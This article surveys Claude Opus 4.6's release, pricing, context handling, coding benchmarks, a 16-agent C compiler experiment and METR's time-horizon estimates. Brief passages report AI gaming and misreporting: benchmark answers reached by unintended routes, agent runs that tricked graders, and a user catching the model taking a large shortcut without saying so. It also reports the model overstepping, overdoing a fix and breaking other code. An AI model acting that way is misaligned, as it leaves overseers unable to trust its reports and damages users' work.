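# Claude Opus 4.6 and the measurement of agentic coding in 2026

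## What Anthropic released on 5 February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. It was then the company's flagship, and its main selling point was agentic coding, meaning long software tasks in which the model itself reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that Opus 4.6 planned more carefully than its predecessor, kept going for longer on such tasks and worked more reliably in large codebases. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so Opus 4.6 now matters more as a case study in measurement than as a product. When it was released, scores on some of the usual tests were approaching the maximum, and evaluators, including Anthropic, relied more on other kinds of evidence.

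### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, gives it tools such as a command line or a browser and lets it call them repeatedly to work towards a goal. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming.

Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* follows one small job, fixing a failing test, through this loop. The harness first sends the model its standing instructions, the list of tools and the programmer's message. The model replies with a call to read the test file. The harness reads the file, adds it to the conversation and sends everything again. In its next three replies, the model calls tools to read the code under test, then to make an edit, then to run the test. After each call, the harness appends the result and resends the whole conversation.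 When the test passes, the model writes a short summary. The loop ends after these five requests because the summary contains no tool call.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Anthropic charges for input and output by the token, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token because the model runs once for each token it writes. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. It must hold the instructions, the model's replies, every file the agent has opened and every line its commands have printed.

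Long tasks become expensive under this arrangement because the harness resends the earlier conversation at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 40 steps the conversation holds 80,000 tokens, but the harness has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 1.64 million. At the input price of $5 per million tokens on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* page, that would cost $8.20. Caching avoids most of this cost because the server saves its work on text it has already processed, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price to reuse it. With caching, the input for the same 40 steps costs about $1.28, including a small surcharge for storing new text. The total still grows with roughly the square of the number of steps.

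Long tasks raise more serious problems than cost. A task of several hours can fill the context window, and models lose focus as the conversation grows, well before the window is full. An agent working alone also has nobody to catch an early mistake, which stays in the conversation and affects the agent's later work.

### The release and its price

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online note from Headless Mode. TechInformed reported that OpenAI began rolling out its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as Opus 4.6 appeared.

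Anthropic kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. For prompts above 200,000 tokens, it charged $10 and $37.50. Under the rule it had already set for its Sonnet models, the higher rates applied to every token in such a request, not only those above the threshold.

A single request with 150,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens therefore cost $1.25, including $0.75 for input and $0.50 for output. A request with 400,000 input tokens and the same output cost $4.75, including $4.00 for input and $0.75 for output. Anthropic later dropped the surcharge, as announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. Ozmen, who writes about the Claude command line, dates the change to 13 March 2026. The larger request has cost $2.50 since then.

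### How much the model reasons

Opus 4.6 can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, a feature Anthropic calls extended thinking. With earlier Opus models, developers switched this on or off and set a fixed token budget for it, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Opus 4.6 introduces adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide whether to reason about each request and how much. The model can also reason between tool calls, according to AWS's guide *Adaptive thinking*. When coding, for example, it can think about a test's output before it picks the next edit.

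The developer controls this with the effort level, which can be low, medium, high (the default) or max. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the level affects all output tokens, including the final text and tool calls as well as thinking, and is a signal rather than a cap. At low effort the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher setting. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that at high effort an agent in Claude Code reads more files and runs more tests before returning to the user.

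Users pay the output price for reasoning tokens, so 20,000 of them cost 50 cents. Changing the effort level mid-session also invalidates the cache, so users pay the full input price for the entire conversation on the next request.

Anthropic warned at launch that Opus 4.6 could overthink. The company wrote that the model's habit of revisiting its reasoning gave better results on hard problems but added cost and delay on simple ones, and it advised users who noticed this to lower the effort setting from high to medium. Some of Anthropic's own test results suggest that extra reasoning did not always improve accuracy either. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's capabilities and safety tests, gives 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at max on MCP-Atlas, a test of multi-step tool use, though the difference may be little more than noise. On BrowseComp, which tests the search for obscure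 facts online, Anthropic also found that the model did better with thinking switched off. When the company later released Opus 5.5, it made medium the default effort setting.

### Working past the context window

Anthropic offered two ways to handle a full context window, either shortening the conversation or enlarging the window.

Compaction, which launched in beta, replaces older parts of a session with a summary. In the process described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the server first detects that the input has passed a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens by default and never less than 50,000. The model then summarizes the conversation so far, including the state of the work, the next steps and what it has learned. The server stores the summary in a special block, and the model continues from there. On later requests, the server drops everything before the block.

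The user pays both for the summary, as output, and for the text the model reads to write it. Anthropic's guide to managing costs notes that compacting a large context is itself a large request. Reading 150,000 tokens costs 75 cents at Opus 4.6's full input rate, or 7.5 cents from the cache, so it is cheaper to compact before a long break than after one. The loss of detail is a more serious problem. One customer whom Anthropic quoted in March said, "Details vanish. You're debugging in circles." The model no longer has access to anything the summary leaves out, which may include the reason it rejected an approach an hour earlier.

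The larger context window avoids the loss of information that comes with summarizing. Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model to accept 1 million tokens, five times as many as Opus 4.5, though at launch only in beta and only on Anthropic's own developer platform. Long prompts carried a surcharge, and the whole conversation is charged as input again at each step. At today's rates, a 900,000-token conversation costs 45 cents in input per step, even when it is read from the cache. By March, about five weeks after launching its summarizing tool, Anthropic was presenting the full window as a way to avoid lossy summaries. The two complement each other for most users, because a task that runs long enough will fill any window.

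Anthropic also doubled the maximum output to 128,000 tokens, so the model could write a large file or a long chain of reasoning without splitting it across several requests. An output of that length costs $3.20.

### Several agents at once

Anthropic introduced agent teams in Claude Code as a research preview. They divide a job among several copies of the model. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how they work in the current version. The user describes the job to one session, the lead, which breaks it into tasks on a shared list and starts the other sessions, its teammates. Each teammate claims a task, and a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same one. A task that depends on another can't be claimed until that other task is complete. Teammates can write to one another directly through a mailbox, and the lead combines the results at the end.

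Each teammate has its own context window, so a team can hold far more material than a single session, but each window also adds to token use. Anthropic estimates that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates work in plan mode, where they write a plan before changing anything. The company recommended teams for work that is mostly reading and splits into independent parts, such as a codebase review. It still advises a single session for sequential work or edits to the same file. As of October 2026, the feature was still experimental, and users had to turn it on themselves.

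### How well the model used a million tokens

A context window of 1 million tokens is of little use if the model loses track of what is in it. Users called this problem "context rot", and Anthropic's main evidence of progress against it was the model's score on MRCR v2, a test that OpenAI publishes. The test presents a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem on a given topic. The model must then reproduce one particular reply, such as the second. The hardest version has eight matching requests, so searching for the topic does not help much, and the model must also keep track of their order. The score is the average similarity between the model's answers and the correct text.

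On the longest prompts, between roughly 524,000 and 1,024,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. Anthropic compared the two figures in its announcement and called the difference "a qualitative shift". However, Opus 4.6 ran at max effort, while Sonnet 4.5 had an allowance of 64,000 thinking tokens. With that same allowance, Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher, at 78.3%, so the difference in settings did not inflate the gap. Outside testers had measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5% on prompts of this length.

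Some prompts are longer than the 1 million tokens that Anthropic's public interface accepts. Anthropic ran these with an internal setting, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the headline score exactly. On the problems that fit within the public limit, Anthropic reports a result within one percentage point of the headline score.

The system card contains a second long-context test, GraphWalks, which asks for more than retrieval. It fills the window with a network of nodes that have meaningless names and tells the model either to list the nodes that lead directly to a given one (its parents) or to find every node exactly so many steps away (a breadth-first search). Here are the results for both tests, with the same thinking allowance for both models:

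| Test and prompt length | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MRCR v2, eight items, up to 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 10.8 |
| MRCR v2, eight items, up to 1M tokens | 78.3 | 18.5 |
| GraphWalks, parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.1 | 81.0 |
| GraphWalks, parents, 1M tokens | 71.1 | 50.2 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 61.5 | 44.9 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search, 1M tokens | 41.2 | 25.6 |

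Scores improved on every row, but by much less on GraphWalks than on MRCR. Opus 4.6 still got worse as the prompt grew, losing a third of its score on the breadth-first search. Sonnet 4.5, oddly, did better on the longer MRCR prompts than on the shorter ones, which is a reason not to read much into the exact size of the MRCR gap.

Sonnet 4.5 was also a convenient comparison. The natural one is Opus 4.5, but it had no window of this size. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran it. This is compatible with the MRCR result, since MRCR mostly tests whether a model can find the right passage, while AA-LCR tests whether it can draw conclusions from many. A coding agent needs both abilities, because it has to recall a function it read two hours ago and work out what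 else will break if it changes that function. Anthropic's evidence is strong for the first ability and much weaker for the second.

### The models that followed

Anthropic soon replaced Opus 4.6 as its flagship. It has since released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model outside the Opus line that it deprecated on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company may retire each model, which for Opus 4.6 is exactly a year after release. If the same interval holds for its successors, Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Opus 5.5 is also cheaper than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page, which now covers the whole line, lists it at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

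Customers can still use Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Anthropic labelled it "Active (legacy)" on the model's page and recommended moving to Opus 5, while the company's December list of models labels it "Active". Both give 5 February 2027 as the earliest retirement date.

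## What the coding tests and early users showed

In the tests Anthropic reported at launch, Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 at command-line work and at diagnosing software failures. It was no better at fixing problems in Python projects and slightly worse at using tools.

| Test | What the model must do | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete 89 tasks from a command line | 65.4% | 59.8% |
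| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 reported problems in Python projects | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| OpenRCA | Find the causes of 335 software failures | 34.9% | 26.9% |
| MCP-Atlas | Complete multi-step jobs with tools | 59.5% | 62.3% |

### What the four tests measure

Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Its tasks range from system administration to training models. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives the example of training a small model on Yelp reviews. The model must be under 150 megabytes and reach 62% accuracy on reviews the agent never sees. Automatic tests check the result, and the agent gets no credit unless every test passes.

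Anthropic ran each task 15 times in three batches, for 1,335 attempts in all. The gain of 5.6 points over Opus 4.5 amounts to about five more tasks out of 89. With that many runs, the gain is unlikely to be luck, but 89 tasks are still a small sample of what programmers do at a terminal.

SWE-bench Verified uses real issues from open-source Python projects. The model is given an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. Hidden tests then check that the change resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. Anthropic averaged scores over 25 runs, and the two models' scores differ by less than one problem in 500.

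OpenAI, which created this version of the test in 2024, published reasons to distrust it 18 days after Opus 4.6 launched. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the answers in training. Opus 4.5 could quote a comment from one official fix word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. A tie at 81% is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were equally good programmers.

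OpenRCA left far more room for improvement. It uses failures from telecom, banking and online-marketplace systems, with 68.5 gigabytes of logs and other monitoring data. The model has to work out which component failed first, when and why. Opus 4.6 fully explained 117 of the 335 cases, up from 90 for Opus 4.5, and scored zero on 136. It improved most on the telecom system, from 18.3% to 32.7%, and least on the banking one, from 33.8% to 37.3%. Anthropic calls the test a simplified proxy for real diagnosis because it does little to test models on long chains of services that depend on one another.

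The drop on MCP-Atlas disappears if the model's high-effort score of 62.7% replaces its max-effort score. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major model release, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* that using the higher score would be cherry-picking. Anthropic kept the max-effort score in its main table and put the high-effort score in a footnote.

### How much the settings matter

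The 65.4% on Terminal-Bench was also a max-effort score. At medium effort Anthropic measured 61.1% with 23% fewer output tokens, and at low effort 55.1% with 40% fewer. The drop from max to low effort was 10 points, nearly twice the model's lead over Opus 4.5, and left it below the older model's published score.

The harness made a similar difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% when Anthropic tested it in Terminus 2, the harness used for Claude, and 64.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic's comparison table uses the higher score, so Opus 4.6 leads there by only 0.7 points, compared with 7.9 when both models ran in Terminus 2.

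Even the wording of the prompt had some effect. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic got 81.4% after telling the model to use its tools more than 100 times if possible and to write its own tests first. With that prompt, the model solved about three more problems, a larger difference than the one between the two Opus models.

### The claim to the highest score

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That was true among the models in its own table, but on the same day OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported 77.3% for the new model, almost 12 points above Opus 4.6.

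OpenAI ran its model at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and did not name the harness. It was probably Codex CLI, because OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64.0%, is close to what Anthropic measured with that harness. If so, the harness may explain part of the gap. Codex CLI raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score by 7.2 points, and subtracting the same amount from the new model's score would leave about 70%, still ahead of Opus 4.6.

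The only other test in both companies' summary tables was OSWorld-Verified, in which an agent operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%. Outside testers could not immediately compare the two models because OpenAI had not yet opened GPT-5.3-Codex to developers through its programming interface. Opus 4.6 did well against the models they could test. Mowshowitz reports that it led the coding rankings on Arena, a site that uses Elo ratings, with 1576 points against 1472 for GPT-5.2. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means winning about 65% of the time.

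Anthropic had also claimed the lead on BrowseComp and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many fields. It later lowered both scores after improving its detection of cheating, meaning answers reached by a route the test's designers did not intend. The score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%, and the single-agent score on BrowseComp fell from 84.0% to 83.7%. Neither change affects a comparison with another model.

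### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Anthropic's most ambitious demonstration of long coding work was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic's safeguards team describes how he had 16 agents write one from scratch. He wanted a compiler, written in the Rust language, that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

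Each agent had its own copy of the code in an isolated container. It chose a task, claimed it by writing a text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. A script then started a fresh session, in which the agent chose its next task. There was no lead agent, and the agents could communicate only through the shared files.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust, without internet access. They used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, along with large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

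Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Nobody was reviewing the code as the agents wrote it, so the agents relied on test results to tell whether they were making progress. He writes that the checks have to be nearly perfect, or the model will solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Agents left alone would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a sample of 1% or 10%. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop that.

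The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each could work on a different failing test or small project. The kernel was a single huge job, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard open-source compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was somewhere in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further rounds could narrow it down. This gave each agent different files to fix.

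The finished compiler had serious gaps:

- On x86, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' version came to more than 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so the compiler hands this step to GCC.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- Its output runs less efficiently than GCC's does with every optimization turned off.
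- It can't build every project, and Carlini rates the Rust code well below an expert's.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but largely failed, because new changes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. The model still did better than Opus 4.5, which had produced a working compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. This comparison is informal, since he does not give the earlier model's budget or say whether it had the same tests.

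Mowshowitz quotes two researchers who questioned how far the result generalizes. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, asked how much work the elaborate tests had taken and how specific they were to compilers. Carlini does not report his hours in his post, so the $20,000 excludes his time, which may have been the scarcest input. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, called the project "very cherry-picked among the space of software engineering projects". He and a colleague had long thought that language models would speed up work the most on jobs like writing a new compiler.

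Both objections seem right. A C compiler has a precise specification, large ready-made test suites and an existing program, GCC, that already gives the correct answer. Most commercial software has none of these. The experiment is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could make progress for two weeks when its work could be checked reliably, but much weaker evidence about projects where people have to decide what the right result is.

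Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the LLVM compiler framework and the Swift language, reviewed the code later in February. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates implementation.

### What early users reported

Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions in the days after the release, mostly from social media. Many users praised the model's planning and its ability to find bugs in large codebases. David Spies wrote that it had found very obscure bugs in a massive codebase by reading the code, without adding debug logs or running anything. Nathaniel Bush said that it had completed a nine-phase restructuring of his code without an error, and he thought Opus 4.5 would have botched it. Another user found that it no longer gave up on difficult formal proofs. Alon Torres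 said that it could handle a wider range of work than before but that its results needed about as much checking.

The most common complaint was about token use. One user's first problem in Claude Code took ten minutes of thinking and used up the quota, though the answer was very good. Another preferred Opus but got about ten times as much done with GPT-5.3-Codex on a $20 plan. Håvard Ihle, who runs the machine-learning test WeirdML, measured an average of 32,000 output tokens per request. Opus 4.6 came first on his test, but because of the expense, he ran each task twice instead of the usual five times.

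Some users also found the model overeager. One described it doing far too much to fix a known hard problem and breaking other things in the process. Another caught it taking a large shortcut without saying so and wished it would ask more questions. A third found that after a few compactions in a job lasting hours, it dropped details of its instructions and followed its own interpretation of the task. Several people also thought Opus 4.6's prose was worse than Opus 4.5's, although Opus 4.6 ranked first on one creative-writing benchmark.

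Users disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex. Rory Watts would not use Opus for coding and had already used Codex to fix Opus's mistakes, but he preferred Opus for other work on his computer. A user called Kevin gave the same bugs to both models because each sometimes solved problems the other couldn't. He found Opus better at following a sequence of instructions and Codex better at debugging complicated logic. Others found Codex faster.

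These reports are anecdotes from people who chose to reply, and Mowshowitz calls his followers a highly unusual group. He suspected that the comparisons favoured Codex partly because frustrated Opus users were more likely to bring up a competitor. The harness had also changed, and one user pointed out that the new agent features in Claude Code might account for some of the differences people attributed to the model.

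Mowshowitz considered Opus 4.6 a substantial upgrade, though not a step change as he thought Opus 4.5 had been. For coding, he saw no clear winner between Anthropic and OpenAI and told serious programmers to try both. He used Claude Code, but admitted that his coding needs were modest and that he had not given Codex a fair trial.

### Where the tests stand in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified is close to saturation, where models score too high for a test to distinguish them. A June table from R&D World (2026) lists 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so each model failed about 25 problems at most. If OpenAI was right that about 82 problems are badly flawed, each model must have passed more than 50 of them, by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the answers.

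Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were also faulty. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the next version fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had time or memory limits too tight for a valid solution, and others had instructions that did not match their tests. Opus 4.6 may therefore have lost some points because of these faults. Vals AI has retired both versions. Its last table for the original, in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), shows GPT-5.5 with the best score, 73.2%. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first on the repaired version, with 91.4%.

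Scores still depend heavily on who runs the test. For GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness on version 2.1, Snorkel AI lists 83.2% and Vals AI lists 57.3%. That gap is far larger than most gaps between rival models, and different settings are the most likely cause.

The Terminal-Bench team then wrote a harder set of 74 tasks, version 3.0, because scores had bunched together. Claude Fable 5 fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8% on the new one. For version 4.0, the team gave agents eight hours per task and removed eight tasks, two of them because every latest-generation model solved them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* now ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. These scores are close to the 65.4% that Opus 4.6 achieved in February, but on far harder tasks.

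Artificial Analysis does not now list OpenRCA or MCP-Atlas among its tests. It runs ITBench-AA, which, like OpenRCA, tests how well agents diagnose software failures, and FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 coding tasks. FrontierCode grades each change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, a stricter standard than passing hidden tests.

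## How METR estimated the model's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how large a job a model can take on by how long the job would take a human. Opus 4.6's 65.4% score on Terminal-Bench doesn't measure this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, the longest it had measured by then, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

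### From timed tasks to a curve

METR tested Opus 4.6 on a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours, and a program can grade every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it determines the time each task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks.

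The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, in a harness METR has tested on a separate set of tasks. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the grader or may have needed more tokens. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. For each model, METR fits h, the 50% time horizon, and β, the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Many tasks come in families of similar ones, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one. To get the confidence interval,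 METR refits the curve many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and for Opus 4.6 it was about 1 hour 10 minutes. This is consistent with METR's published figures, in which a later correction raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. With h at 12 hours, β is 0.595. The curve then predicts success on about 81% of attempts at a one-hour task, 66% at four hours and 40% at 24 hours, so the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

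### What the figure does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

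The hours also represent the time a task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A developer who already knows the code might finish a 12-hour task in far less time.

The horizon also isn't the share of jobs that the model can do, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Other skills can have very different horizons. In a note on the measure's limits, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. METR adds that some tasks aren't worth automating until a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. It can't estimate a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

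### The correction of 3 March

METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, 15 days after the release. The estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake was in the regularization, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to stop it from following noise too closely. METR's penalty discouraged large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. Opus 4.6 passed most of the suite, so the data constrained the upper part of its curve well and the rest poorly. A flatter curve through the same high success rates reaches 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon. In the example above, holding the one-hour prediction at 81% and lowering β from 0.595 to 0.55 moves the horizon from 12 hours to about 14.7. Weak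 models fail most of the tasks, so the data constrain the lower part of their curves, and the same flattening made their horizons too short.

### How far the estimate depends on the analysis

Having found one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter. It published the results using data up to 20 March, and most of the alternatives lowered the figure for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
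| --- | --- |
| First estimate, 20 February | about 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected estimate, 3 March | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Counting every short task as a success shortens the model's 50% horizon by three hours, even though the change can only improve its record. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon changed much in this test, probably because its horizon was closest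 to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

The result on private tasks alone looked more suspicious. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a developer could in principle train a model on them. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, or nearly five of its 12 hours. Almost all of the drop came from five public machine-learning research problems that METR had taken from a test called RE-Bench. On the four that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered, the average success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 96.5% for Opus 4.6. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 was also good at similar optimization problems in Anthropic's internal tests, so the scores may well be genuine, but the 12-hour estimate still depends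 heavily on a handful of tasks.

The human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank so high partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise, which gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

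METR also tried about ten other curves, which gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. METR reports that version's horizon only after the noise correction, which lowered it by 6% to 7 hours 51 minutes. This implies an uncorrected horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

At least one alternative raises the figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that horizons rise by 28 to 47% if the analysis includes failed human attempts. METR leaves these out, although someone giving up after ten hours is evidence that a task is long.

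All the figures in the table fall within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only barely does. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions, and the interval already accounts for it. But several reasonable analyses give a horizon of seven to nine hours, so 12 hours is better read as a high estimate than as a midpoint.

### The trend and the forecasts

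Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its numbers from METR's data file, gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex were both near six hours, so Opus 4.6 doubled the best previous result. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood around METR's chart as going "from feverish to panicked".

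Opus 4.6's lead is less certain than it looks. On private tasks alone, its time horizon was only about 20% longer than its rivals' six hours, and METR's note warns against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead. However, METR regards comparisons between models as somewhat more reliable than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks and their errors are therefore related.

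In METR's long-run trend, which goes back to 2019, the time horizon doubles every six to seven months. Growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon would have grown from 4.9 hours to about 6.2 at the old pace, or 7.7 at the new one. The estimate of 12 hours is well above both figures, but its confidence interval includes them, so Opus 4.6 alone can't show that progress had accelerated again.

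The trend is much more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler's changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Treating every doubling as an equal step is a subtler problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a range Opus 4.6 was well past. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

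Few people had expected such a high figure. In an informal online poll before METR's measurement, respondents guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, ranking the two models in the wrong order. The poll's organizer first extrapolated a much higher number for Opus 4.6 from other benchmarks, but he discounted it because he suspected Anthropic of publishing its most flattering scores.

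In a longer-range forecast on 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By 5 March she was calling this much too conservative, for reasons given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and put more weight on the raw results. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and she now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

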